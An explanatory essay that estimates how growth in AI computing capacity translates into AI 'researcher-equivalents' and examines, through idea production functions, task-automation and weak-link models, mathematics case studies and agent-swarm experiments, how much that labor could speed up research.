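# Converting growth in AI compute into growth in research labor

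## Counting AI systems as researchers

Research labor is the work of finding new knowledge. Until recently, people did nearly all of it, but AI systems now do some. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI systems at the company write research code, monitor running experiments and give staff technical help. Such systems run on specialized chips, so a given stock of chips can supply some amount of research labor. That amount grows as companies install more chips and improve the software on them.

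In many economic models, long-run growth is the product of research input (total research effort, measured in full-time researchers) and idea productivity (the rate of progress per unit of that input). Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tracked both across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that research input rose substantially while idea productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They conclude that exponential growth continued because large increases in research effort made up for the falling productivity.

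Adding human researchers is slow because populations grow slowly and a scientist takes decades to raise and train. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in computing, points out that the number of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the capacity sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The average since 2022 includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow toward that rate, which is still much faster than the scientific workforce has ever grown.

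### Tokens, compute and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Producing each token takes about two arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), for each parameter the model uses. Parameters are the numerical settings fixed by training, and many large models use only some of them, the active parameters, for any one token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and therefore uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

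Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to create a model. For the leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Inference compute is the computation used each time the model runs, and only this compute turns into labor. The same chips can often be used for both. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used about 44% of them for inference and the rest for training and experiments.

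The H100-equivalent is a common unit for comparing chips of different power. The H100 is a data-center chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about the future of AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents based on their processing performance. In Epoch AI's data, an A100, Nvidia's previous model, counts as about 0.32 of an H100, and an MI300X, from Nvidia's competitor AMD, counts as about 1.3. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

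H100-equivalents measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference. A chip generating tokens has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and large models are spread across many chips that must exchange data. For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares hardware by its memory and communication links as well as its operations per second. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents can therefore understate how fast the supply of AI labor is growing.

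An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, reading files, running programs, looking at the results and trying again. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count each continuously running session of a model, such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, as one agent. The number of "concurrent agents" is the number of these sessions running at the same moment.

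### From chips to researchers

Early estimates compared a model's output with the rate at which a person produces words. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, reconstructs one such estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson assumed that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Running the model on the same chips, at 10¹² FLOP per token, would produce 3 million tokens per second. Davidson divided this by 10 tokens per second, his figure for a person, to get 300,000 copies of GPT-4 working in parallel.

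The weak step is choosing a token rate for a person. *Counting AGIs* lists several candidates, from 1.16 tokens a second for typing to 5.28 for reading and 13.33 for a generous total of writing, thinking and speaking. This choice alone can change the count more than elevenfold, and none of these rates measures whether the model's words accomplish anything.

Tasks make a better standard. One takes a task that a skilled person finishes in a known time, has a model do it, and counts the tokens. Using tests from METR, a nonprofit that measures which software tasks AI systems can complete, Epoch AI put GPT-5's consumption at 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Multiplying the tokens by the FLOP per token gives the compute per human-equivalent hour, and with it the basic identity:

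researcher-equivalents = (inference compute available in a year × share given to research) ÷ compute per human-equivalent hour ÷ hours in a working year

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that would replace one full-time human researcher on a stated set of tasks. The figures below are round numbers that illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any actual company.

| Step | Illustrative value |
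|---|---|
| Chips running models | 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Useful work per chip | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second |
| Inference compute available in a year | 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Share given to research | 10%, or 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Compute per human-equivalent hour | 500,000 tokens × 200 billion FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Human-equivalent hours in a year | 6.3 billion |
| Hours in a working year | 2,000 |
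| Researcher-equivalents | about 3 million |

The useful work per chip is about a tenth of an H100's peak performance in low-precision arithmetic. That is within the 5% to 30% that Epoch AI assumes for inference, where chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 10% share is a pure assumption.

The estimate of three million is uncertain. Varying only the tokens per hour and the FLOP per token across Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5 gives estimates from about 500,000 to about 30 million. Epoch AI's own calculation for OpenAI, which covered all kinds of work, has a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million workers.

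The growth rate of researcher-equivalents is easier to reason about than their number, because a constant error in any term cancels out. If inference compute grows 3.3-fold a year and nothing else changes, researcher-equivalents also grow 3.3-fold a year. If better software also halves the compute needed per human-equivalent hour each year, they grow 6.6-fold. The research share cannot exceed 100%, so if it starts at 10%, raising it can multiply researcher-equivalents by at most ten in total. Lasting growth must therefore come from more computing power or from less compute per hour of work.

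### Which tasks the count covers

The compute per human-equivalent hour varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, while the METR software tasks take many more. The same chips can therefore do the work of more translators than programmers, and an estimate from programming tasks needs to be checked before it is applied to chemistry or history.

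People can do many tasks that current models cannot do with any amount of computation, and for those tasks the number of researcher-equivalents is zero. This is why Epoch AI warns against reading its estimate for OpenAI, about 7 million digital workers, as 7 million jobs that AI could fill. A researcher's job involves different tasks, so three million researcher-equivalents at debugging code are not equivalent to three million researchers if the job also includes choosing the research question or handling live cell cultures.

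OpenAI's coding agents contribute unevenly across research activities. OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of activity and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A full count of AI research labor would subtract the time people spend steering the agents, which a plain tally of agent hours does not do.

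The required success rate also matters. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran agents on the same tasks with a range of token budgets and found that a model's capability depends on how much compute it uses at inference. An agent can use extra tokens to work for longer, or to make several parallel attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. A model may therefore need much more compute to match an hour of human work nearly always than to match it half the time, so an estimate that omits the success rate is hard to compare with others.

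### Hours, speed and quality

"A million AI researchers" can mean a million sessions running at once, the working hours of a million people, or the output of a million people. These quantities can differ by large factors.

The simplest way to count AI systems as researchers is by the hours they work. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that runs continuously does about four full-time weeks in one. Li and Bye use this conversion to turn concurrent agents into employees, and they state that it compares only working hours. OpenAI also counts hours. It reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. This measures how long the agents ran, and OpenAI expects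 the overall pace of research to lag behind such metrics.

Speed is the amount of work an agent does in an hour of real time. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as putting it at 10 to 100 times human speed for reading and writing. In the identity, compute per human-equivalent hour refers to an hour of human work, however long the machine takes to do it, and the yearly total of compute already includes nights and weekends. Multiplying the result by four for continuous running, or by ten for speed, would therefore count the same computation twice.

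The illustrative 3 million researcher-equivalents could be 720,000 agents running day and night at human pace, or 72,000 running at ten times human pace. Both groups supply the same amount of labor, but the faster one could finish a ten-month chain of reasoning in one month, provided that no step had to wait for an experiment.

The quality of research work is hard to convert into hours. A model's time horizon measures part of it. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. A model with a one-hour time horizon can work for a billion hours without finishing a month-long project, unless a person or another program splits the project into pieces and combines the results. Other aspects of quality, such as originality or the judgment to drop a bad idea, have no accepted measure.

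Copies of one model lack the variety that helps a group of researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that instances of the same model share their biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He argues more broadly that adding research input may not increase progress proportionally. A factory with twice the workers and machines can at least make twice as much of the same product, but two teams that discover the same thing have produced only one discovery. Some steps must also follow others, because a researcher cannot analyze an experiment before it has run. Trammell accepts that AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start from identical knowledge and share their logs and code.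 He still expects a limit, at any given time, on how many researchers a field can use productively. Ten times the researcher-equivalents should therefore produce less than ten times the progress, though nobody has measured the difference well.

### Evidence for each term

Estimates of inference compute start from chip volumes, revenue and prices, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compiles from company earnings commentary, analysts and media reports. Usage records and research budgets provide evidence on the share used for research. Evidence on compute per human-equivalent hour comes from timed task tests, experiments that vary a model's computation, and token prices. The length of the working year is a convention. The identity does not cover how much progress the resulting labor produces. Evidence on that comes from economic theory and from laboratories, where the pace of work also depends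 on equipment and experiments.

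## Theory: how fast research input must grow

The number of researcher-equivalents is not enough to predict progress, because the same effort yields less as ideas become harder to find. Economists model this with an idea production function, an equation for the growth of knowledge. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses this version, written here with S for research input:

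growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. S includes the work of both people and AI, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster knowledge grows when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling S doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of the added researchers duplicate others' work. At λ = 3/4, doubling S makes knowledge grow only 1.7 times as fast.

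The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they do not get harder. If β is 3, each time knowledge doubles, a given research input produces one-eighth as much growth.

Suppose knowledge grows by a steady percentage each year. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. S^λ grows λ times as fast as S, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. Steady progress therefore requires:

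growth rate of S = (β/λ) × growth rate of A

If the number of researchers stayed constant, knowledge would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. In the long run, the rate of progress depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and so on population growth, unless machines can do research.

### Past growth in research input

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research input in the United States grew 4.3% a year on average from 1930 to 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses this estimate to study how AI could speed up technology. Bloom and colleagues measured research input as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of skilled workers. Productivity growth slowed somewhat even as this input grew, so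 idea productivity fell by about 5% a year, slightly faster than input rose.

These figures depend on the choice of wage series. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less talented. If so, wages for researchers of constant ability have risen faster than graduates' wages. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) adds one percentage point to yearly wage growth, which reduces the estimated yearly fall in idea productivity to 4.1%. Using GDP per person instead of wages gives 4.4%.

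The main estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.1 if λ is 1. If λ is 3/4, the same historical data give a β of 2.4, because duplicated work then explains part of the fall in idea productivity. The ratio β/λ is about 3 either way, so each 1% of growth in knowledge has required about 3% more research input. Economists can therefore estimate this ratio without knowing λ, which is hard to measure.

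Human research input may not keep growing this fast. In Jones's rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s, research input grew 3% a year. One percentage point of that came from a larger labor force, and the other two came from a rise in the share of workers doing research. That share cannot rise forever.

### Growth of 2.5-fold a year

We take 4.5% as the yearly growth in research input that sustained past progress. This is between the 4.3% by which input actually grew and the roughly 5% that would have fully offset the fall in idea productivity. Because β/λ is a constant in the model, making progress m times as fast requires input to grow m times as fast.

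At high rates, this comparison needs log points, which are 100 times the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of 4.5% a year is 4.4 log points, and growth of 2.5-fold a year, the recent trend in AI computing power sold, is 92. If all of that computing growth became growth in research labor, it would sustain progress at 92/4.4, or roughly 20 times the past rate. Knowledge that used to double in about 50 years would double in about two and a half. (Dividing plain percentages, 150% by 4.5%, would wrongly give 33.)

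The multiple depends on the historical baseline. If 3% yearly growth in research input was enough to sustain past progress, as in Jones's accounting, the multiple is about 30. The number of researchers in the OECD countries, China and Russia also grew about 3% a year between 1994 and 2015, according to a count in Bloom and colleagues' appendix. If the baseline is 5%, the multiple is about 19.

A larger uncertainty is whether growth in computing becomes growth in total research input. While AI does a small part of research, even very fast growth in AI labor adds little to the total. If AI supplies a tenth of research input and grows 2.5-fold while human input grows 4.5%, the total grows 19% that year. The multiple of 20 applies only once AI supplies nearly all the input, and only if AI can replace researchers at every task. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the tasks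 left to people are weak links that delay the gains.

### A jump in input compared with continuing growth

To raise progress immediately to m times its past rate, research input S must jump by a factor of m^(1/λ), because progress at any given level of knowledge is proportional to S^λ. Duplicated work makes this jump larger. To sustain the faster rate, S must then keep growing m times as fast as before, whatever the value of λ.

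| Progress relative to the past | Jump needed if λ = 1 | Jump needed if λ = 3/4 | Yearly growth in input needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 9% |
| 5 times | 5-fold | 8.5-fold | 25% |
| 10 times | 10-fold | 22-fold | 55% |
| 20 times | 20-fold | 54-fold | 141% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar calculation for a century of progress in a decade. With λ at 3/4 and past input growth of 4% a year, they find that input must jump 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year, for a total rise of about 620-fold. They get the 40% by multiplying the yearly percentage by ten. Multiplying growth in log points by ten instead gives 48% a year and a total rise of about 1,100-fold.

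A one-time jump in research input speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose input rises tenfold overnight and then goes back to growing 4.5% a year. At λ = 3/4, progress at first runs at 5.6 times its old rate. Jones's formula for how growth returns to its long-run rate implies that half of the extra speed is gone in about five years. The lasting benefit is a lead in knowledge of about 52 years, the time it takes input growing 4.5% a year to rise tenfold.

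The speed fades because β applies to accumulated knowledge, not to time. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so a field that advances 20 times as fast uses up its easy ideas 20 times as fast. With λ at 1, idea productivity would fall by 60% a year instead of 4% or 5%, and research input growing 2.5-fold a year would only just offset this. If input growth then dropped back to 4.5% a year, half of the extra speed would disappear in about 13 months.

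If research input grew 2.5-fold a year without an initial jump, progress would take time to reach 20 times its past rate. Jones's formula gives three to four and a half years to get halfway there, assuming that progress starts at its past rate and AI already supplies nearly all research input. Over the first decade, the model yields about 120 years' worth of past progress if λ is 3/4 and about 140 if λ is 1, compared with about 200 at the full rate throughout. Research input would have risen about 9,500-fold by the end of the decade.

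### How much work AI researchers would duplicate

The value of λ matters most for these early years. Bloom and colleagues use 3/4 as an alternative to 1, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5. If λ were 0.5, the jump in research input needed for 20 times past progress would rise to 400-fold.

Estimates of λ based on human researchers may not apply to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of what looks like duplicated work is due to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people tend to go into research first. Additional copies of an AI model would be as able as the first, which suggests a λ closer to 1. But copies that share the same biases may duplicate each other's work more than people do.

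λ may also fall as input grows, because steps that have to wait for earlier results become a larger share of the work that is left. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with a harsher model for this case, in which the growth rate of knowledge depends on the logarithm of S. In that model, ten million times as much research input speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even if ideas never get harder to find. Ten years of 2.5-fold growth would speed it up about eightfold. Past data cannot settle which model is right, since human research input has never grown nearly this fast.

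### Objections to the model

In the fully endogenous growth models that began with Paul Romer's work in 1990, β is 0. A constant number of researchers then sustains constant growth, and a 20-fold jump in research input would permanently raise the rate of progress 20-fold if λ is 1. If these models were right, the requirement derived above would be far too strict. But they predict that US growth would have risen with the number of researchers, and productivity growth is no faster than in 1930 even though research input has risen roughly 20-fold since then.

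Later versions avoid that prediction by assuming that new researchers spread out over a growing number of products, which keeps research per product, and therefore growth, constant. Jones answers that β is above 0 within individual products too, so spreading research across more products cannot explain the whole pattern. The evidence for this is broad but not uniform. In the appendix by Bloom and colleagues, idea productivity rises on one of the two measures for cotton.

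A different objection is that productivity is a poor measure of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) matched patents to US firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar had risen. Counts of heavily cited and breakthrough patents rose similarly. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% early in the period and by 0.48% near the end. Firms with faster growth in patents also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. Only the growth that patents did not account for declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, such as changes in regulation or market structure, or weaker benefits from other firms' ideas.

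Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones could matter more for growth. Their result is also compatible with the model. A constant number of patents per unit of research corresponds to a β of 1, because a constant flow of new ideas is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. β would be 0 only if patents per unit of research rose in proportion to the whole stock of ideas. A β between 0 and 1 would still require research input to grow, though more slowly than the economy-wide estimate implies. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI research labor could produce more ideas than the model predicts, while other obstacles limit the effect of those ideas on the economy.

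Some economists also question percentage growth as the benchmark. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series asked why ideas should count as harder to find merely because each further percentage gain takes more work. This objection is fair for some technologies. Jones puts β for Moore's Law at about 0.2, which means that a fixed absolute gain, such as adding a million transistors to a chip, has become easier. For the economy as a whole, β is about 3, and any value above 1 means that even fixed absolute gains take more and more research.

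New fields could also make new ideas less difficult to find, because a young field has many easy ones left. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarizes his 2023 model in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. The number of possible combinations grows explosively, but exceptionally good ones are so rare that the result is ordinary exponential growth. The economy-wide figures already include the effect of new fields. Digital computing and genetic engineering both appeared between 1930 and 2015, yet idea productivity fell over that period. AI might open more new fields per unit of research than people have, in which case a given growth in research input would sustain faster progress than the historical ratio implies.

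## Task models: research that is only partly automated

The estimate of 20 times past progress assumes that AI can do every research task. If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks limit the gain, however cheap and plentiful AI labor becomes.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI does a fraction f of the work k times as fast, then:

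speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

When the AI's part becomes instant, f/k falls to zero and the speedup reaches its maximum, 1/(1 − f). For example, if AI can do nine months of a ten-month project (f = 90%), the project still takes at least one month, so the speedup is at most 10-fold.

Much of the gain comes well before AI is instant. In Duraisamy's example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, and the whole job goes about 1.65 times as fast. AI that was only ten times as fast would give a speedup of 1.56, and instant AI would give 1.67. Raising the automated share, f, does much more, especially as it approaches 100%. Going from 40% to 50% lifts the maximum speedup from 1.67 to 2, while going from 90% to 99% lifts it from 10 to 100.

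The fraction f is a share of working time before AI arrives. A step that takes up little of that time, such as getting a paper through peer review, can take up most of the project's time once the other steps are fast. Duraisamy calls the calculation simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks keep their proportions.

### When AI labor cannot replace human labor

The time-share bound treats each step as a fixed amount of work. Researchers often have some choice, though. A chemist with cheap simulations can run more of them and do fewer experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

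Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is AI labor, L is human labor, and a is the weight on AI labor. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of labor replaces the other, is 1/(1 − r). If r is 1, the elasticity is infinite and AI labor can replace people entirely. If r is negative, the elasticity is below 1, so the two kinds of labor are complements and the scarcer one limits output.

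Suppose a is 0.5, r is −1 and L is 1. The elasticity is 0.5, and the formula simplifies to Y = 2K/(K + 1). One unit of AI labor gives an output of 1, ten units give 1.82, and a hundred give 1.98. Even unlimited AI labor would only double output to 2, so the laboratory would have to hire more people to increase it further.

This result depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same weights, unlimited AI labor multiplies output by 1.35 if the elasticity is 0.3, and by 512 if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, output has no maximum. Anyone who argues that unlimited AI labor would add little to research is therefore claiming that the elasticity is low, and it takes measurement to settle whether it is.

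### People move to the remaining tasks

In the example above, people go on doing what they did before. In practice, when AI takes over the data analysis, the analysts can work on something else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the maximum output of research when AI labor is unlimited and people move to the tasks that AI cannot do:

maximum output = L / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

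All tasks have equal weight in this model, so f is now the share of tasks that AI can do. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If f is one-half and σ is 0.5, maximum output is four times what people could produce alone. Unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks would double output even if nobody switched tasks. Output would double again if people moved to the other half, because they could spend twice as long on each task.

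| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum output, σ near 0 | Maximum output, σ = 0.3 | Maximum output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

When σ is near 0, the formula gives the time-share bound again. If AI does nine-tenths of the work on each project, a scientist can take on ten times as many projects but must still do the remaining tenth of each. At higher σ, plentiful AI work can partly replace human work, so the maximum is higher.

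The bottleneck also moves as f rises. Suppose there is nine times as much AI labor as human labor, and σ is 0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks, output is 3.6 times what people could produce alone. Doubling the AI labor raises this only to 3.8, because people are the bottleneck. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, output is 10 times the human level, and doubling the AI labor raises it to about 18, because people are no longer the bottleneck. In this model, people are the bottleneck as long as the share of tasks AI can do is smaller than AI's share of total labor. In that case, adding chips helps little until models can do more kinds of work.

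The formula probably overstates how easily people can move between tasks. It assumes that anyone can do any task equally well, but a statistician may need years of training to run a cell culture, and the laboratory may not have the equipment for another person.

### Weak links in models of economic growth

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put partial automation into a model of long-run growth. They divided the production of both goods and ideas into tasks, and assumed that machines take over more of the tasks over time. Their main result, as Clancy explains it in *What if we could automate invention?*, is that growth accelerates rapidly if machines can do all of the work of invention, but stays steady if people still have to do some of it and that part is important enough.

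The formula for maximum output helps explain this. If f stops rising, even unlimited AI labor can raise research output only to its maximum. After that, output grows only as fast as the number of researchers, and the faster progress fades, as it does after any one-time jump in research input.

Research input can keep growing faster than the number of people only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. Suppose the number of people is constant, AI labor is unlimited and σ is 0.3. For research input to grow 2.5-fold a year, the share left to people must fall by 47% a year. If people start with half of the tasks, they would have 26% after one year, 14% after two and 7% after three. If σ were 0.5, the share would need to fall by only 37% a year. Growth in computing power therefore becomes growth in research input only if models also take over new tasks at about this pace.

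*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies automation in US history. In its model, either machines or people can do each task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks weak links because the weakest one limits total output. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87% of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. By this estimate, better machines contributed little unless they also took over new tasks.

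The 87% figure depends on knowing which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got this from queries to ChatGPT's Deep Research, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their evidence on computers doesn't rely on this measurement. Since 2000, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen, so the fall is consistent with computers being complements. But both findings are about the whole economy, and research may have a different elasticity of substitution.

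Jones and Tonetti also project that if AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth will rise to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. In his other paper on the subject, Jones gives the example of research, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

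Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. Much of the dispute is about how soon automation will come. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, but expects at least 30%, believing that automation will happen earlier than they assume. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

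These replies are compatible with the formula. With σ at 0.3, research output can explode or stall depending on how fast f rises, and past automation is weak evidence of how fast it will rise if AI learns new tasks much faster than earlier machines did. The outcome may also differ between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models the gain in each field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

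### What people still do in mathematics

Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields to automate because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Three results from the fall of 2026 suggest which steps people still do.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. The problem had been open for decades. According to their account, quoted in computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came up with the main ideas, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

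Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did similar work on *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The known running time grows with the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower that exponent of 2. An internal Anthropic model proved that one can, lowering it to 1.9992. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the proof and strengthened the result.

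The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, needed people at a different point. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach early on, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within a week.

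In all three cases, AI did the part that used to take the longest. People still gave early direction, checked the work, and made the result simple enough to understand. Checking was only partly a human task, since Lean did most of it for the Riemann hypothesis, while Khanna and his colleagues did their own. Automating the slowest step moves the bottleneck to other steps. The weeks it took to check and rewrite a proof mattered little when finding one took years, but the time and cost of checking matter far more if models produce proofs every day.

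We cannot calculate f from these cases without records of the hours people spent on each step, including on failed attempts. The cases are also famous successes in a field that suits AI unusually well.

Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* uses a model of team size to explain why individual mathematicians can now produce research-grade results with AI, even though AI is associated with larger teams elsewhere. AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory does more of it and at first needs more people. But AI also reduces the number of people needed for each piece of work. In fields where most tasks can be written down as explicit procedures, this second effect eventually outweighs the first and teams shrink. In the model, the turning point is near complete automation, so in most fields, growing teams would be compatible with a high f.

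Doing a whole job is a harder test for AI than proving a single theorem. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested AI models against its employee standard, and none met it. A model could fail this test and still do most of an employee's tasks well, so the result is stronger evidence against full automation of the job than against a high f.

### Limits on dividing work among many agents

Even if AI could do every research task, a laboratory might not be able to use all of its AI labor at once. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. The standard idea production function has no such limit and allows progress at any speed, given enough research input.

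Trammell therefore adds a second requirement, "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams. In his model, the scarcer of research input and parallelization technology limits progress. He thinks research input has usually been scarcer so far, which would explain why economists have paid little attention to parallelization technology.

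If AI makes research input grow very fast, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If this technology keeps up with research input, the standard model still holds. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell does not claim to know which will happen. He also notes that AI could speed up research without adding more agents, for example if each agent develops better judgment about what to try.

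Part of the limit comes from the order in which steps must be done. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates groups of agents working on tasks in which each step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. In any such task, the longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If that chain contains a tenth of the total work, a group can finish at most ten times as fast as one agent, which is the same time-share bound as before.

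In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that swarms of current models mainly add speed. In the experiments he reviews, more agents solve many problems faster, but the gain on harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He also cites OpenAI figures showing that tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experiments need their own chips and a researcher may use extra tokens to design better experiments instead of more of them. Naam says that the data are thin and that he expects to revise his view.

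The philosopher Toby Ord reached a more favorable estimate, summarized in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, but could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, close to the values that economists use for human researchers. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. If the same rate held at larger scales, using a million agents would have the same effect as giving one agent between 700 and 16,000 times as many tokens.

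Ord and Naam could both be right, because Ord measures how many tokens a single agent would need to match a swarm, while Naam looks at how hard a problem the swarm can solve. If a single agent needs vastly more tokens to solve a slightly harder problem, even an efficient swarm will gain little on the hardest problems.

However, some swarms do better than separate agents. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share their findings in a common folder while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. A team of communicating agents did as well as four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could, which goes against the idea that more agents only add speed. Still, the teams solved at most about 8% of the test.

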